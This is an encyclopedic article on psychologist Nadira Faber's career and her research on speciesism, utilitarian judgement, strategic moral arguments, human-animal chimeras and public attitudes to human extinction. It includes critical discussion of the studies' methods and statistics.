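# Nadira Faber: her career from Göttingen to Oxford, Exeter and Bremen, and her research on moral judgement

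## Training, posts and collaborators

Nadira Faber is an experimental social psychologist who runs controlled studies of how people think about and act towards one another. Since 2023 she has been a full professor at the University of Bremen in Germany. Before that, she spent more than a decade at Oxford, where she worked in both psychology and philosophy, and held an overlapping post at Exeter. On her Bremen profile page, she says her central research question is how people trade off their own interests against those of others.

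Faber studies cooperation and helping in small groups, what people regard as right and wrong, and speciesism, which means giving individuals different moral worth because of their species. Writing about the Paris climate agreement in *Nadira Faber's Posts*, on a blog run by Oxford philosophers, she compared fossil fuels to a field shared by several farmers. The grass lasts as long as each farmer keeps to one cow. Any single farmer does better by adding a second, but if they all do so, the field fails. She wrote that people who reasoned in purely economic terms would probably act selfishly, but that psychological research gives grounds for more optimism.

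### From Munich to Bremen

Faber took a BSc and an MSc in psychology at the University of Munich, then spent three years on a PhD in social and economic psychology at the University of Göttingen, where she worked on how groups make decisions. In 2012 she moved to England, where she held two postdoctoral posts at Oxford, the first in experimental psychology and the second in philosophy, where she worked on practical ethics. Her earlier biographies at The Conversation and in Social Science Space's *Nadira Faber* also include a spell at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands during the same three postdoctoral years, but her Bremen profile does not mention it.

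Sources give different dates for when she became independent. In an older Oxford profile, she says she became a research fellow and principal investigator (a researcher who directs her own projects) in mid-2015. Her Bremen page lists her as leading her own lab, at Oxford and Exeter together, since 2017. Most likely both dates are right, and 2017 is when the lab began to span the two universities. The 2015 date fits with her three postdoctoral years, which began in 2012, and Social Science Space was introducing her as a research fellow by February 2016.

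Exeter is the least documented part of Faber's career. The University of Oxford mentions only "a position" in Exeter's psychology department, and her public biographies give neither her title there nor the month she started. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) lists only Oxford addresses, but she could still have joined Exeter in 2017, because researchers often list the institution where they did the work rather than the one they have since joined. Two papers from October 2019 add an Exeter address. They are *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber), on public attitudes to human extinction, and *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues). Faber also held visiting positions at VU Amsterdam and Leiden University, but their dates are not published.

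Faber dates her move to Bremen to "mid 2023", while the University of Bremen, in *Prof. Dr. Nadira Faber*, says she has held her post since April of that year. April is probably the formal date of appointment, since the German summer semester begins then. Any account that describes her as still employed at Exeter is out of date.

Faber published her early papers under the surname Faulmüller. The Uehiro Oxford Institute lists two of them among her key publications: a 2013 commentary with Maslen and Santoni de Sio on the indirect psychological costs of cognitive enhancement (the use of drugs or other means to improve mental performance), and a 2014 review with Schelle, Caviola and Hewstone of public attitudes to such drugs.

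### A psychologist among philosophers

The institute was called the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics until recently. Practical ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with actual decisions, such as whether surgeons may use animal organs or healthy people may take drugs to think faster. The Centre's *Annual Report 2023-24* still uses the old name, lists the philosopher Roger Crisp as director, and describes new Wellcome Trust funding for a consortium that will study radical disagreements about values.

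An experimental psychologist is useful to the Centre largely because philosophers' arguments about policy tend to contain claims about what people think, which psychologists can check. In a post on the Centre's blog, for example, Faber noted that several academics had argued that "brain doping" with drugs such as Ritalin is unfair to those who abstain, and that the general public sees it as cheating. Psychologists can study whether people believe it is unfair and how that belief affects them, but whether it is unfair is an ethical question.

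The same division applies to two ideas that Faber's research borrows from philosophy. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Philosophers have argued for two centuries over whether it is true, while Faber and her colleagues study how far ordinary people think this way, and in which situations. With speciesism, Caviola and colleagues began by separating two senses of the word. Calling people speciesist in the normative sense means that they are doing something wrong, while in the descriptive sense it means only that they value individuals according to species. Caviola and colleagues used only the descriptive sense, so a finding that most people are speciesist leaves open whether they ought to be. But they also wrote that a psychological link between speciesism and other prejudices would strengthen the philosophical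 case against speciesism.

Besides Faber, others at the Centre regularly ran experiments, including a group in experimental bioethics. According to BioXPhi's *News & Media*, the psychologist Joshua Rottman arrived as a visitor in September 2022. He was later the second author of a study with Faber on human-animal chimeras.

Faber founded and led the Social Behaviour and Ethics Lab while she was a junior principal investigator in both experimental psychology and practical ethics. Its members mainly ran behavioural experiments on cooperation, helping and cognitive enhancement, and combined them with ethical analysis and some neuroscience. The Oxford Martin School, an Oxford institute that funds research across disciplines, partly funded the lab. In-Mind's *Nadira Faber* lists her as a Fellow there. A grant she received under the School's Programme on Collective Responsibility for Infectious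 Disease supported the work on speciesism, including the questionnaire she developed with Caviola and Everett to measure it.

### Collaborators and credit

Almost all of this is joint work with the same few people. Lucius Caviola's career is the most closely tied to hers. He took a master's degree in experimental psychology at Oxford in 2014–2015 and a doctorate there from 2015 to 2019, according to the University of Oxford's *Lucius Caviola*. He names Faber and Julian Savulescu as his supervisors. His dissertation, *How we value animals*, comprises 18 studies with a total of 8,218 participants, and much of what Faber has published on animals grew out of it. The two were already writing together before he began the doctorate. Besides the 2014 review, they wrote a blog post, which she signed as Faulmüller, about charities that advertise how little they spend on administration. They pointed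 out that nobody buys a car because its maker spends little on administration; buyers care about what they get for their money. Caviola is now an assistant professor at Cambridge and studies how societies will respond to advanced AI.

Stefan Schubert was the first author of the extinction study and worked with Faber, Caviola and Guy Kahane on *Humans first*, a 2022 paper on why people value animals less than humans. He and Caviola share an interest in effective altruism, the movement of people trying to do the most good with the resources they have. OxTalks lists a talk they gave in Oxford in May 2018 on "(in)effective giving", and they have since published a book on the psychology of effective altruism.

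Kahane and Savulescu are philosophers. Kahane led the 2018 paper that introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire. Faber, Caviola, Savulescu and Jim Everett also worked on it. Kahane has continued to write papers with Faber, up to the chimera study of 2025. Savulescu holds the Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics and directs a centre for biomedical ethics in Singapore. Everett, a psychologist, was at Oxford with Faber when they developed the speciesism questionnaire.

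Outside this Oxford group, Faber works with Jan Häusser of the University of Gießen. They study how bodily states such as hunger, stress and lack of sleep affect people's performance in groups and their prosocial behaviour (acting to benefit others). They published a theoretical article on sleep deprivation and caffeine with Norbert Kerr in 2017, the hunger experiments in 2019 and a review of research on stress and hunger in 2022.

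Author order is a rough guide to how much of this research is Faber's own, though it is only a custom and can't show who had which idea. In psychology, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the established researcher who supervised the project or whose lab housed it. Faber comes last on the speciesism, extinction and hunger papers. The convention fits the work Caviola did as her doctoral student well, but it is less informative for the hunger paper, whose first author has his own department in Gießen. On a 2021 paper about helping when help is risky, she and Jörg Gross marked themselves as joint first authors. She is eleventh of fourteen authors on a 2025 *Nature* paper about social decisions and the frontal cortex.

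### Current work

At Bremen, Faber holds the chair for social psychology and work and organisational psychology, leads the Social and Economic Psychology Unit and teaches social psychology to bachelor's and master's students. She remains an associate faculty member in philosophy at Oxford and a research associate at the Uehiro Oxford Institute. According to the university, she also does applied research on sustainability and the self-serving use of natural resources.

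Faber's current research includes work on whether the moral arguments people give are their real reasons. In *The strategic use of harm-based moral arguments*, Morgenroth, Ryan, Click and Faber (2025) ran seven studies on women's control over their own bodies, with 3,431 participants. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* that the topics were abortion and the decriminalisation of sex work, and that all the participants were Americans recruited online. Both supporters and opponents said that harm mattered greatly to their position. But when the researchers measured participants' general moral outlook, concern about harm did not predict their position. Concern for fairness was associated with support, and concern for purity with opposition.

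That result alone would not show that anyone was using harm as a tactic, because a person can care no more than average about harm in general and still sincerely believe that sex work is harmful. In the experiments, which are better evidence, the researchers told some participants that decriminalisation increases harm and others that it reduces harm. Opponents who read that it increases harm rated harm as highly important to their view, while those who read that it reduces harm gave harm less importance and relied on fairness or purity instead. In two further studies, Democrats and Republicans both judged arguments from harm to be the most convincing ones to use on political opponents. "Strategic" may still be a strong word for the shift in opponents' reasons, since people can change their reasons to protect an opinion without noticing.

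In a companion project, Morgenroth, Ryan, Arnold and Faber found in two American samples that people treat choices about the body as moral questions more often when the body is a woman's. They found no such gap for behaviour unrelated to bodily autonomy.

Morgenroth has continued the work without Faber. *Democrats' and Republicans' Support for Women's and Men's Bodily Autonomy* (Morgenroth, Schwab-Reese and Hartley, 2026) was preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly filed their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data. Preregistration matters for judging all these studies because it makes it harder to try many analyses and report the one that worked, or to present a surprise as a prediction. The researchers had predicted that Republicans would value liberty more highly than Democrats, but among their 407 participants the two groups valued it equally. Because they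 had filed their plans, they had to report the failed prediction and explain why they had dropped one of the planned analyses.

In her other current line of research, Faber returns to animals. A chimera is an organism with cells or tissues of different genetic origins, such as a pig that carries human cells. In 2003 the bioethicists Jason Robert and Françoise Baylis argued against creating human-animal chimeras because they would cause "inexorable moral confusion". They argued that people rely on a sharp line between humans and animals, and would no longer know what they owe to a creature that straddles it. Devolder, Rottman and colleagues (2025), with Faber as last author, tested this prediction with members of the public in three studies, reported in *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?* They preregistered the first and third studies.

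In the first study, 499 American adults rated how right or wrong it is to transplant animal hearts and kidneys into people. The average was 0.85 on a scale from −3 (very wrong) to 3 (very right), and most participants rejected the idea that a transplant makes the patient less human. In the second, 182 British adults compared the moral value of chimeras with that of ordinary humans and pigs on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant equal value. A human with a pig's heart scored 4.06, no different from any other human. A pig with a human heart scored 4.25 and a pig with human brain cells 4.66, so human parts raised the pig's moral value somewhat, though nearly three-quarters of participants chose the midpoint.

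The researchers suspected that people had expected the brain cells to make the pig cleverer. So in the third study they told 330 Americans about rats with implants of human brain tissue and made clear that the tissue should not change the animals' mental abilities. The increase in moral value shrank to 4.20. Participants gave the implanted animals the same moral rights as ordinary ones and thought experiments on them equally acceptable. About three-quarters rated the rats zero per cent human, and nearly as many said the same even of chimpanzees with such implants.

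Willingness to eat bacon fell from 5.46 for an ordinary pig to 4.27 for a pig with human brain tissue, a much larger shift than any in moral value. The researchers attribute this to a general dislike of unnatural food, but acknowledge that they are speculating.

For the chimeras that Devolder and colleagues described, the evidence against Robert and Baylis is strong. It gives weaker support to their further claim that they found no sign the public *will* be confused, because participants answered questions about animals they had never met. The studies also did not cover pigs that grow a mostly human organ for transplant into a patient, which much of the current research is working towards. Devolder and colleagues acknowledge that people might see such an organ as more human than a pig's own, and react differently.

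## Questionnaires and dilemmas about utilitarianism and animals

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Psychologists have mostly studied utilitarian thinking with trolley dilemmas. In the footbridge version, a runaway train is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to push someone else off a bridge onto the tracks. Pushing is the utilitarian choice, since five deaths are worse than one, but a large majority of people are reluctant to do it. Researchers have usually treated the minority who approve as the utilitarian thinkers.

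*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017; in print 2018) argued that such dilemmas measure only people's willingness to sacrifice one person to save more. They leave out what the researchers see as the core of utilitarianism, an impartial concern for everyone's well-being. Someone might approve of pushing because they care a great deal about the five, or because killing does not trouble them much, and their answer does not show which. The person answering also sacrifices nothing. A utilitarian should give up a good deal to help distant strangers, and many people who would push the man have no intention of doing that.

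The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale gives two scores. People rate nine statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to accept harm to some for a greater overall good. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, a later study that used the scale, lists all four, including the statement that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would yield the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five measure impartial beneficence, which means valuing the greatest overall welfare no matter who receives it. One is that people must sacrifice their own leg if nothing else will save another person's life in an emergency.

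Among the general public, the two scores are largely independent, so whether someone would push the man off the bridge is a poor guide to how much they would do for strangers. Kahane and colleagues found that people with more empathy tended to score higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, the two scores were closely correlated, presumably because philosophers know that utilitarianism endorses both ideas.

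Some of the statements measure more than they are meant to. A person can believe that everyone's welfare counts equally and still deny that morality can require someone to sacrifice a leg. Another instrumental-harm item says that a short period of political oppression is right if nothing else will secure people's overall well-being. Someone may reject it simply because they doubt that the oppression would be short.

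### The Speciesism Scale

Older questionnaires about animals had the same problem. One asked whether most cosmetics research on animals is "unnecessary and invalid", which leaves no sensible answer for someone who thinks the research is scientifically sound but morally appalling. Caviola and colleagues wanted a scale that measured moral views separately from such factual beliefs. They also wanted utilitarians and their opponents to be able to give the same answers if they agreed on how much species matters morally.

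They sent draft statements to experts, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Oscar Horta, and then tested 27 of them on 1,108 Americans. Statements about whether it is wrong to eat fish, milk or meat formed a separate cluster, so the researchers left them out. People who rejected speciesism were more likely to object to eating animals, but the link was only moderate. The final scale has six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

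- Animals always count for less than humans, morally speaking.
- Humans have a right to use animals in any way they want.
- Keeping animals in circuses to entertain people is morally acceptable.
- Trading animals like possessions is morally acceptable.
- Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, such as protection from killing or torture (scored in reverse).
- Medical experiments that we would not do on any human are morally acceptable on animals.

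The average score was 3.64, slightly on the side of disagreement. To see whether the scale captured a lasting attitude or a passing mood, the researchers gave it to 677 people and invited them back four weeks later. The 333 who returned gave very similar answers, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two occasions. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relationship.)

In a third study, 242 Americans also completed established questionnaires on prejudice, empathy and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). The right-hand column below gives each correlation after removing the part that social dominance orientation accounts for.

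| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | With social dominance controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation | 0.42 | – |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |

The researchers set a stricter threshold than usual for statistical significance because they were running many tests. In a sample of this size, a correlation of 0.17 at best barely meets that threshold, so the evidence on homophobia is weak.

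Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is a psychological prejudice like other prejudices, but their correlations support only the narrower claim that people who rank humans far above animals are somewhat more likely to hold prejudices against groups of humans. A liking for hierarchy may connect the two attitudes, but the study cannot show that it causes either, since participants answered everything in one sitting. Nor does a correlation by itself make speciesism a prejudice. Political conservatism also correlated with speciesism, at 0.25, and that is no reason to call conservatism a prejudice. The stability of speciesism over four weeks does not show that it is a prejudice either, because people's considered moral beliefs are stable too.

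The scale also predicts what people do. In one study, 140 Americans divided 100 points between two charities in each of three pairs, and the researchers donated real money in proportion. On average, participants gave 68 points to humans over animals, 72 to people with severe mental disabilities over chimpanzees, and 69 to dogs over pigs. The more speciesist participants were, the more they gave to the first charity in each pair. The standardised coefficients had absolute values of 0.46, 0.30 and 0.27 after the researchers controlled for demographics, social dominance, empathy and other social attitudes, and beliefs about how intelligent each group is and how much it can suffer.

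The points cost participants nothing, so the final study asked for their time. Ninety-nine students at a British university chose between reading and commenting on material from a group seeking legal rights for chimpanzees and doing the same for a homelessness charity. The 33 who chose the chimpanzees averaged 2.73 on the Speciesism Scale, and the 66 who chose homeless people averaged 3.31. With the other measures held constant, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of choosing the homelessness charity by 3.43. (The paper's text puts the increase at 195%, which does not match its own table.)

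The students could also take a snack. Those who picked beef jerky or pork crackling averaged 3.47 on the scale, against 2.98 for those who picked peanuts or rice crackers. According to the paper's abstract, speciesism predicts food choice over and above related measures, but in the analysis that included those measures the result fell short of significance (p = .07). The researchers also did not check which students were vegetarian. And since all the students filled in the scale first, some may have chosen a charity or a snack to stay consistent with their answers.

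### Do people value animals less because of their minds?

One objection is that people may value animals less because they think animals are less intelligent or suffer less, not because of their species. If so, the concept of speciesism would be redundant.

The donation study provides some evidence against this. Participants rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than people with severe mental disabilities (67 against 54 out of 100) and about equally able to suffer, yet gave the chimpanzees only 28 points. However, participants who were more speciesist thought that animals were less intelligent and suffered less. The study cannot show whether those beliefs lead to speciesism or help people justify it.

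A better test is to tell people what the animal's mind is like and then make them choose. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) did this in six studies, five of them preregistered. They wanted to explain moral anthropocentrism, the view that humans should have moral priority over other beings, whatever the reason. They recruited 2,217 Americans and kept 1,919 after excluding those who failed checks or did not finish.

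In Study 1a, 250 participants read about scientists who were studying how chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans solve puzzles. Some individuals of each species had "lower" mental capacity, with no self-awareness or ability to plan. Others had "higher" capacity, with some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as guilt. Participants also read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of the individuals could feel pain equally. They then imagined that two individuals had a lethal disease and there was medicine for only one.

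| Who needs the medicine | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human higher, chimpanzee lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Human lower, chimpanzee higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |

Two-thirds of participants chose the human even when the chimpanzee had the more capable mind (the last row). If mental capacity were the whole explanation, they should have chosen the chimpanzee there and been indifferent in the middle two rows. Capacity made a difference, but a smaller one than species. It also mattered more in choices between two chimpanzees, where 48% favoured the more capable one, than in choices between two humans, where only 32% did.

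Some participants may not have believed what they read. The researchers asked everyone to rate the individuals' minds and excluded 41 people who still rated the chimpanzees lower, but including those people did not change the pattern. Participants may also have imagined that the humans had some particular ability, such as better moral judgement, even though the overall level was equal. Caviola and colleagues think this unlikely because the instructions were so explicit.

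Study 1b described chimpanzees with human-level or superhuman minds. When the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 53% of participants chose the human, 29% chose the chimpanzee, and 18% called the choice even. Participants clearly preferred humans over chimpanzees, but the share choosing the human was not a statistically reliable majority.

Philosophers who defend human priority have a more refined version of the objection. They argue that a severely impaired human still has a high moral status because humans typically reason and plan. Real animals cannot be used to test this, so Study 2 used invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. Some participants read that typical Atlans were as intelligent as humans, and others that they had minds like monkeys'. In both versions, a few individual Atlans were exceptions. 55% of participants put humans ahead of Atlans from the intelligent species and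 60% put humans ahead of Atlans from the simple species, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the philosophers' account, Atlans from the intelligent species should have fared much better than those from the simple one.

The individual's mental capacities mattered more. When participants had to choose between helping an intelligent Atlan from the intelligent species and helping a human with basic capacities, their average answer was to flip a coin. The preference for humans is therefore strong but not unconditional, and it is considerably weaker when the alternative is an intelligent alien than when it is an intelligent ape.

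### Two kinds of speciesism

People might favour humans because they think everyone should look after their own species, much as parents look after their own children. Caviola and colleagues call this species-relativism. Or they may think humans are worth more, so even a chimpanzee ought to save a human before another chimpanzee. The researchers call this species-absolutism.

Whether people think humans matter more or think each species should look after its own, they should want a human rescuer to save humans. Study 3a separated these two views by varying the rescuer's species. An accident had trapped a group of humans and a group of chimpanzees with similar mental abilities, and a single rescuer, either a human or a chimpanzee, could bring food to one group. When the rescuer was human, 79% of participants said the food should go to the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said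 it should go to the chimpanzees. Participants seem to have held some of both views, since it is hard to explain why most favoured the chimpanzees in the second case if they thought only that humans matter more, and hard to explain why that majority was smaller if they thought only that each species should look after its own.

Study 3b tested absolutism most clearly, because the rescuer had no member of its own species to save. An Atlan had to choose between saving a human and saving a Bredlan, a member of another alien species, and all three were equally intelligent. Seventy-two per cent of participants said the Atlan should flip a coin, 18% said it should save the human and 10% said it should save the Bredlan. This shows a small bias towards humans, but most of the preference for humans over intelligent aliens seems to be loyalty to one's own species.

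In Study 4, 82% of participants would help a human before a monkey, but only 63% would help a human before an Atlan, an alien with the same mental capacity as the monkey. To help a human, 57% would actively harm the monkey and 35% would harm the Atlan. The researchers tentatively suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals, but people may instead find it harder to imagine a very intelligent monkey than a very intelligent alien.

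### Killing a few to save many

The instrumental-harm questions in the Oxford scale concern human victims. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, a view he summed up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may not override humans' protections for the greater good, but with animals we should just add up the benefits and harms. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, note that several philosophers have assumed that ordinary people think this way. Shelly Kagan, for example, expected most people to accept killing one rabbit to save five.

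*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2021) reports ten studies with 4,662 participants. In the first, each participant read about one species. A virus was about to kill 100 individuals, and the only way to find a vaccine was to infect and kill ten healthy ones. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), where 4 meant neither right nor wrong. The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas, 4.35 for dogs and chimpanzees, 4.56 for squirrels and 4.85 for pigs. Among participants who read about humans, 65% said that killing the ten would never be right, however many it saved, compared with 25% of those who read about pigs.

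The researchers conclude that people grant animals the same kind of protection as humans, but a weaker form of it, and weaker still for animals they value less. Nozick's slogan is roughly right for pigs, since the average participant leaned towards approving the sacrifice. But if people simply counted lives, the average should have been close to 7, and hardly anyone should have ruled out killing ten pigs however great the benefit.

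People were less averse to harming animals than humans, partly because they thought animals suffered less and had simpler minds. But the difference persisted in further studies, where the researchers described animals that could suffer more and think better than some humans. This again suggests that species itself affects people's judgements. Kahane and Caviola argue that these findings remove the main intuitive support for Nozick's hybrid, though the findings cannot show that it is false.

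### Children, adolescents and adults

With the developmental psychologist Luke McGuire, Faber has studied whether people value species so much early in life, as one might expect if they did so by nature. *The Development of Speciesism* (McGuire, Palmer and Faber, 2022) compared 479 people, divided into children aged 9 to 11, young adults aged 18 to 21 and older adults. It used a version of the Speciesism Scale adapted for children. The children were less speciesist than both adult groups. They were less likely to classify farm animals as food, thought that people should treat farm animals better, and found eating meat less acceptable.

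Children might value animals more than adults do because they give less weight to species, or because they give less weight to intelligence. In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, including McGuire and Faber, separated these explanations with a story about magical snow that had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so. Participants in the United States and Spain, including children aged 6 to 10 in both countries, then chose which of two sinking boats to save. The researchers scored saving the person as −1, saving the monkey as 1 and being unable to decide as 0.

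When the person and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. In Spain, adults averaged −0.60 and children −0.18. On average, children in both countries preferred a monkey cleverer than any human to a clever person, while adults leaned slightly towards the person. So children seem to give species less weight than adults do. American children also cared less about intelligence than American adults did, but there was no clear difference in Spain.

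The difference between children and adults was not statistically significant when Spanish participants chose between one person and five monkeys. Caviola and colleagues also point out that the adults and children did not always take part under the same conditions. The American adults answered an online survey alone, while a researcher read the questions aloud to the children.

Evidence on teenagers suggests that speciesism peaks in adolescence rather than rising steadily with age. Caviola and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by McGuire, Fry and Faber as finding that people downgrade animals particularly in adolescence. Faunalytics' *Adolescents Are More Speciesist Than Adults*, a summary for animal advocates that is most likely about the same paper, reports the researchers' suggestion that as teenagers learn more about how farms produce meat, those who keep eating it may cope with the conflict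 by valuing animals less.

The participants in that study were mostly white and British, so the peak may not appear in other groups. The study also compared different age groups at one time, so it cannot show whether today's teenagers will become less speciesist as they get older or are more speciesist than their parents' generation ever was. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require following the same people from childhood into adulthood.

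## How the public judges human extinction

### Parfit's three outcomes

In her research on animals, Faber studies how much weight people give to species when they compare individuals. In 2019 she, Schubert and Caviola asked whether people care about the survival of the human species itself, and not only about the people who would die if it ended.

They took the question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of these and the death of everyone the worst, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He thought it was the difference between 99% and everyone dying, and predicted that most people would disagree. Philosophers often cited the prediction, but according to Schubert nobody had tested it.

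If only deaths matter, going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people is four times as bad as going from 80% to extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, the first 80% is 6.4 billion deaths, and the remaining 20% is 1.6 billion.

But the survivors could have descendants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that the future could hold 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) human lives. Extinction would prevent all of them, whereas most would still be lived if humanity recovered from the 80% catastrophe. Since 10¹⁶ is about 1.5 million times the 6.4 billion deaths in that catastrophe, counting descendants makes the step from 80% to 100% far worse than the step from zero to 80%, even if Bostrom's estimate is a thousand times too high.

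This calculation needs an ethical premise, that it is good for new happy people to come into existence, and a factual one, that humanity would recover. If the population instead stayed permanently at a fifth of its former size, the 80% catastrophe would also prevent 80% of future lives, and the step from no deaths to 80% would again be four times as bad as the step from 80% to everyone. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), summarising their chapter in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that economists' population models do not guarantee a recovery. If a disaster destroyed people, physical capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three models they examined would predict one.

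Schubert and colleagues changed Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They also replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and left the cause of the catastrophe open. The lower figure should make it easier to agree with Parfit, both because recovery is more plausible and because extinction adds more deaths. Killing 99% of people causes 99 times as many deaths as killing the remaining 1%, but killing 80% causes only four times as many as killing the remaining 20%. The study was therefore a harder test of his prediction about the public than the one he had in mind.

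### The 2019 study

The researchers first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. On seven-point scales, participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (6.01 on average) and thought funding prevention was more important than funding other government areas such as education and health care (5.43). They expected the future to be roughly as good as the present (4.48, where 4 meant equally good). Those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51). Participants were close to neutral (4.45) on the ethical premise behind Bostrom's argument, that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence.

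The main experiment was preregistered and had 1,251 British participants. A control group ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who put no catastrophe first and 100% last then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Only 23% chose thekind of answer that Schubert and colleagues count as finding extinction "uniquely bad", which is that the 80% to 100% difference is greater.

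Four other groups read altered versions. One read about zebras instead of humans. The researchers expected people to feel less for individual zebras, and so to give more weight to the loss of the species. They chose zebras because zebra extinction would have little effect on humans. Another group read that the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, so humanity could die out without anyone being killed.

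A third group saw the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The last group read that humanity would go on to a very long future without war, crime or depression, either straight away or after recovering from the 80% catastrophe.

The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a drastic, permanent loss of humanity's potential. The table shows how many people in each group found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who gave the expected ranking.

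| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) | 24 of 65 (37%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Zebras | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) | – | – |
| Utopia | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) | 63 of 82 (77%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |

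Without a prompt, most people in all three lay samples thought the step from no deaths to 80% of people dying was worse than the step from 80% to extinction, as Parfit had predicted. The other versions all raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, but in the American sample the effect of sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059). The evidence that people judge extinction differently when nobody is killed is therefore weaker than the evidence on zebras or the reminder.

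Several test statistics printed for the British experiment do not match its counts. The paper gives a chi-square of 8.82 for the zebra condition against the control group (chi-square measures how far the groups differ from what chance would produce). That is the value for the American sample, but the British counts give about 20.1. For the utopia condition against the control group, the paper gives 30.30, but the counts give about 119. The printed values understate both differences, so the conclusions stand.

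The percentages also exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including 201 of the British participants. In a 2018 talk, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert said he would not read too much into such answers, because online surveys always produce some that are hard to understand. But the researchers excluded 22% of the British reminder group for this reason and only 10% of the zebra group, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

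Someone who does not rank extinction last can hardly think it uniquely bad, so it is reasonable to count everyone excluded as a "no". The British shares then become 19% in the control group, 40% for zebras, 38% for sterilisation, 39% for the reminder and 67% for utopia. The differences from the control group remain, but the reminder no longer looks more effective than the zebras. This affects the Oxford students most, because a third of their control group gave another ranking. That group's share drops from 37% to 24%, not far above the general public's.

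Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to preventing it. That view could also be a result of their involvement. The researchers recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups on existential risk, where many had probably already come across Parfit's argument.

### Do people overlook the future?

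Schubert and colleagues argue that the public answers this way because people feel strongly for the victims, and so concentrate on the immediate deaths, and because they neglect the long-term consequences. The main evidence for neglect is the effect of the reminder, which Schubert said in his talk added no new information and only pointed out what participants could have worked out for themselves.

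However, the reminder was also a short version of Parfit's own argument. Participants read that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future, and that extinction would leave no future at all. Some may have taken this as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. No group saw a matching reminder of what 6.4 billion deaths would involve. When an audience member asked about a version that stressed suffering, Schubert said the team had not considered it. Half of the British participants who read the reminder and gave the expected ranking still thought the step from none to 80% was worse, so forgetting about the future cannot be the whole explanation.

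The utopia version is poor evidence of neglect because it changes what is at stake. Someone who has thought hard about the future and expects it to be mediocre could sensibly give one answer in the control group and the opposite answer in the utopia group. The utopia text also stresses the loss of all human knowledge and culture, and it states that humanity will recover to its original size, whereas the reminder only calls recovery possible. Schubert and colleagues attribute the extra effect to the quality of the future, but the certainty of recovery may account for some of it. Schubert himself called the utopia text "a very strong manipulation" and said that a weaker one might persuade fewer people.

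He also suggested that people may care less about extinction because they are pessimistic, citing a preliminary study in which participants expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. The published results give this little support, since the 183 Americans expected it to be slightly better. But they did not expect a utopia, and people who expect the future to be much like the present have less reason to share Parfit's view.

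People may also care less about future generations even when they think about them. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports 15 studies in which participants gave future generations less moral concern than present-day groups that already receive little. Even participants who typically care deeply about future generations did this. If so, reminding people of the future will have only a limited effect.

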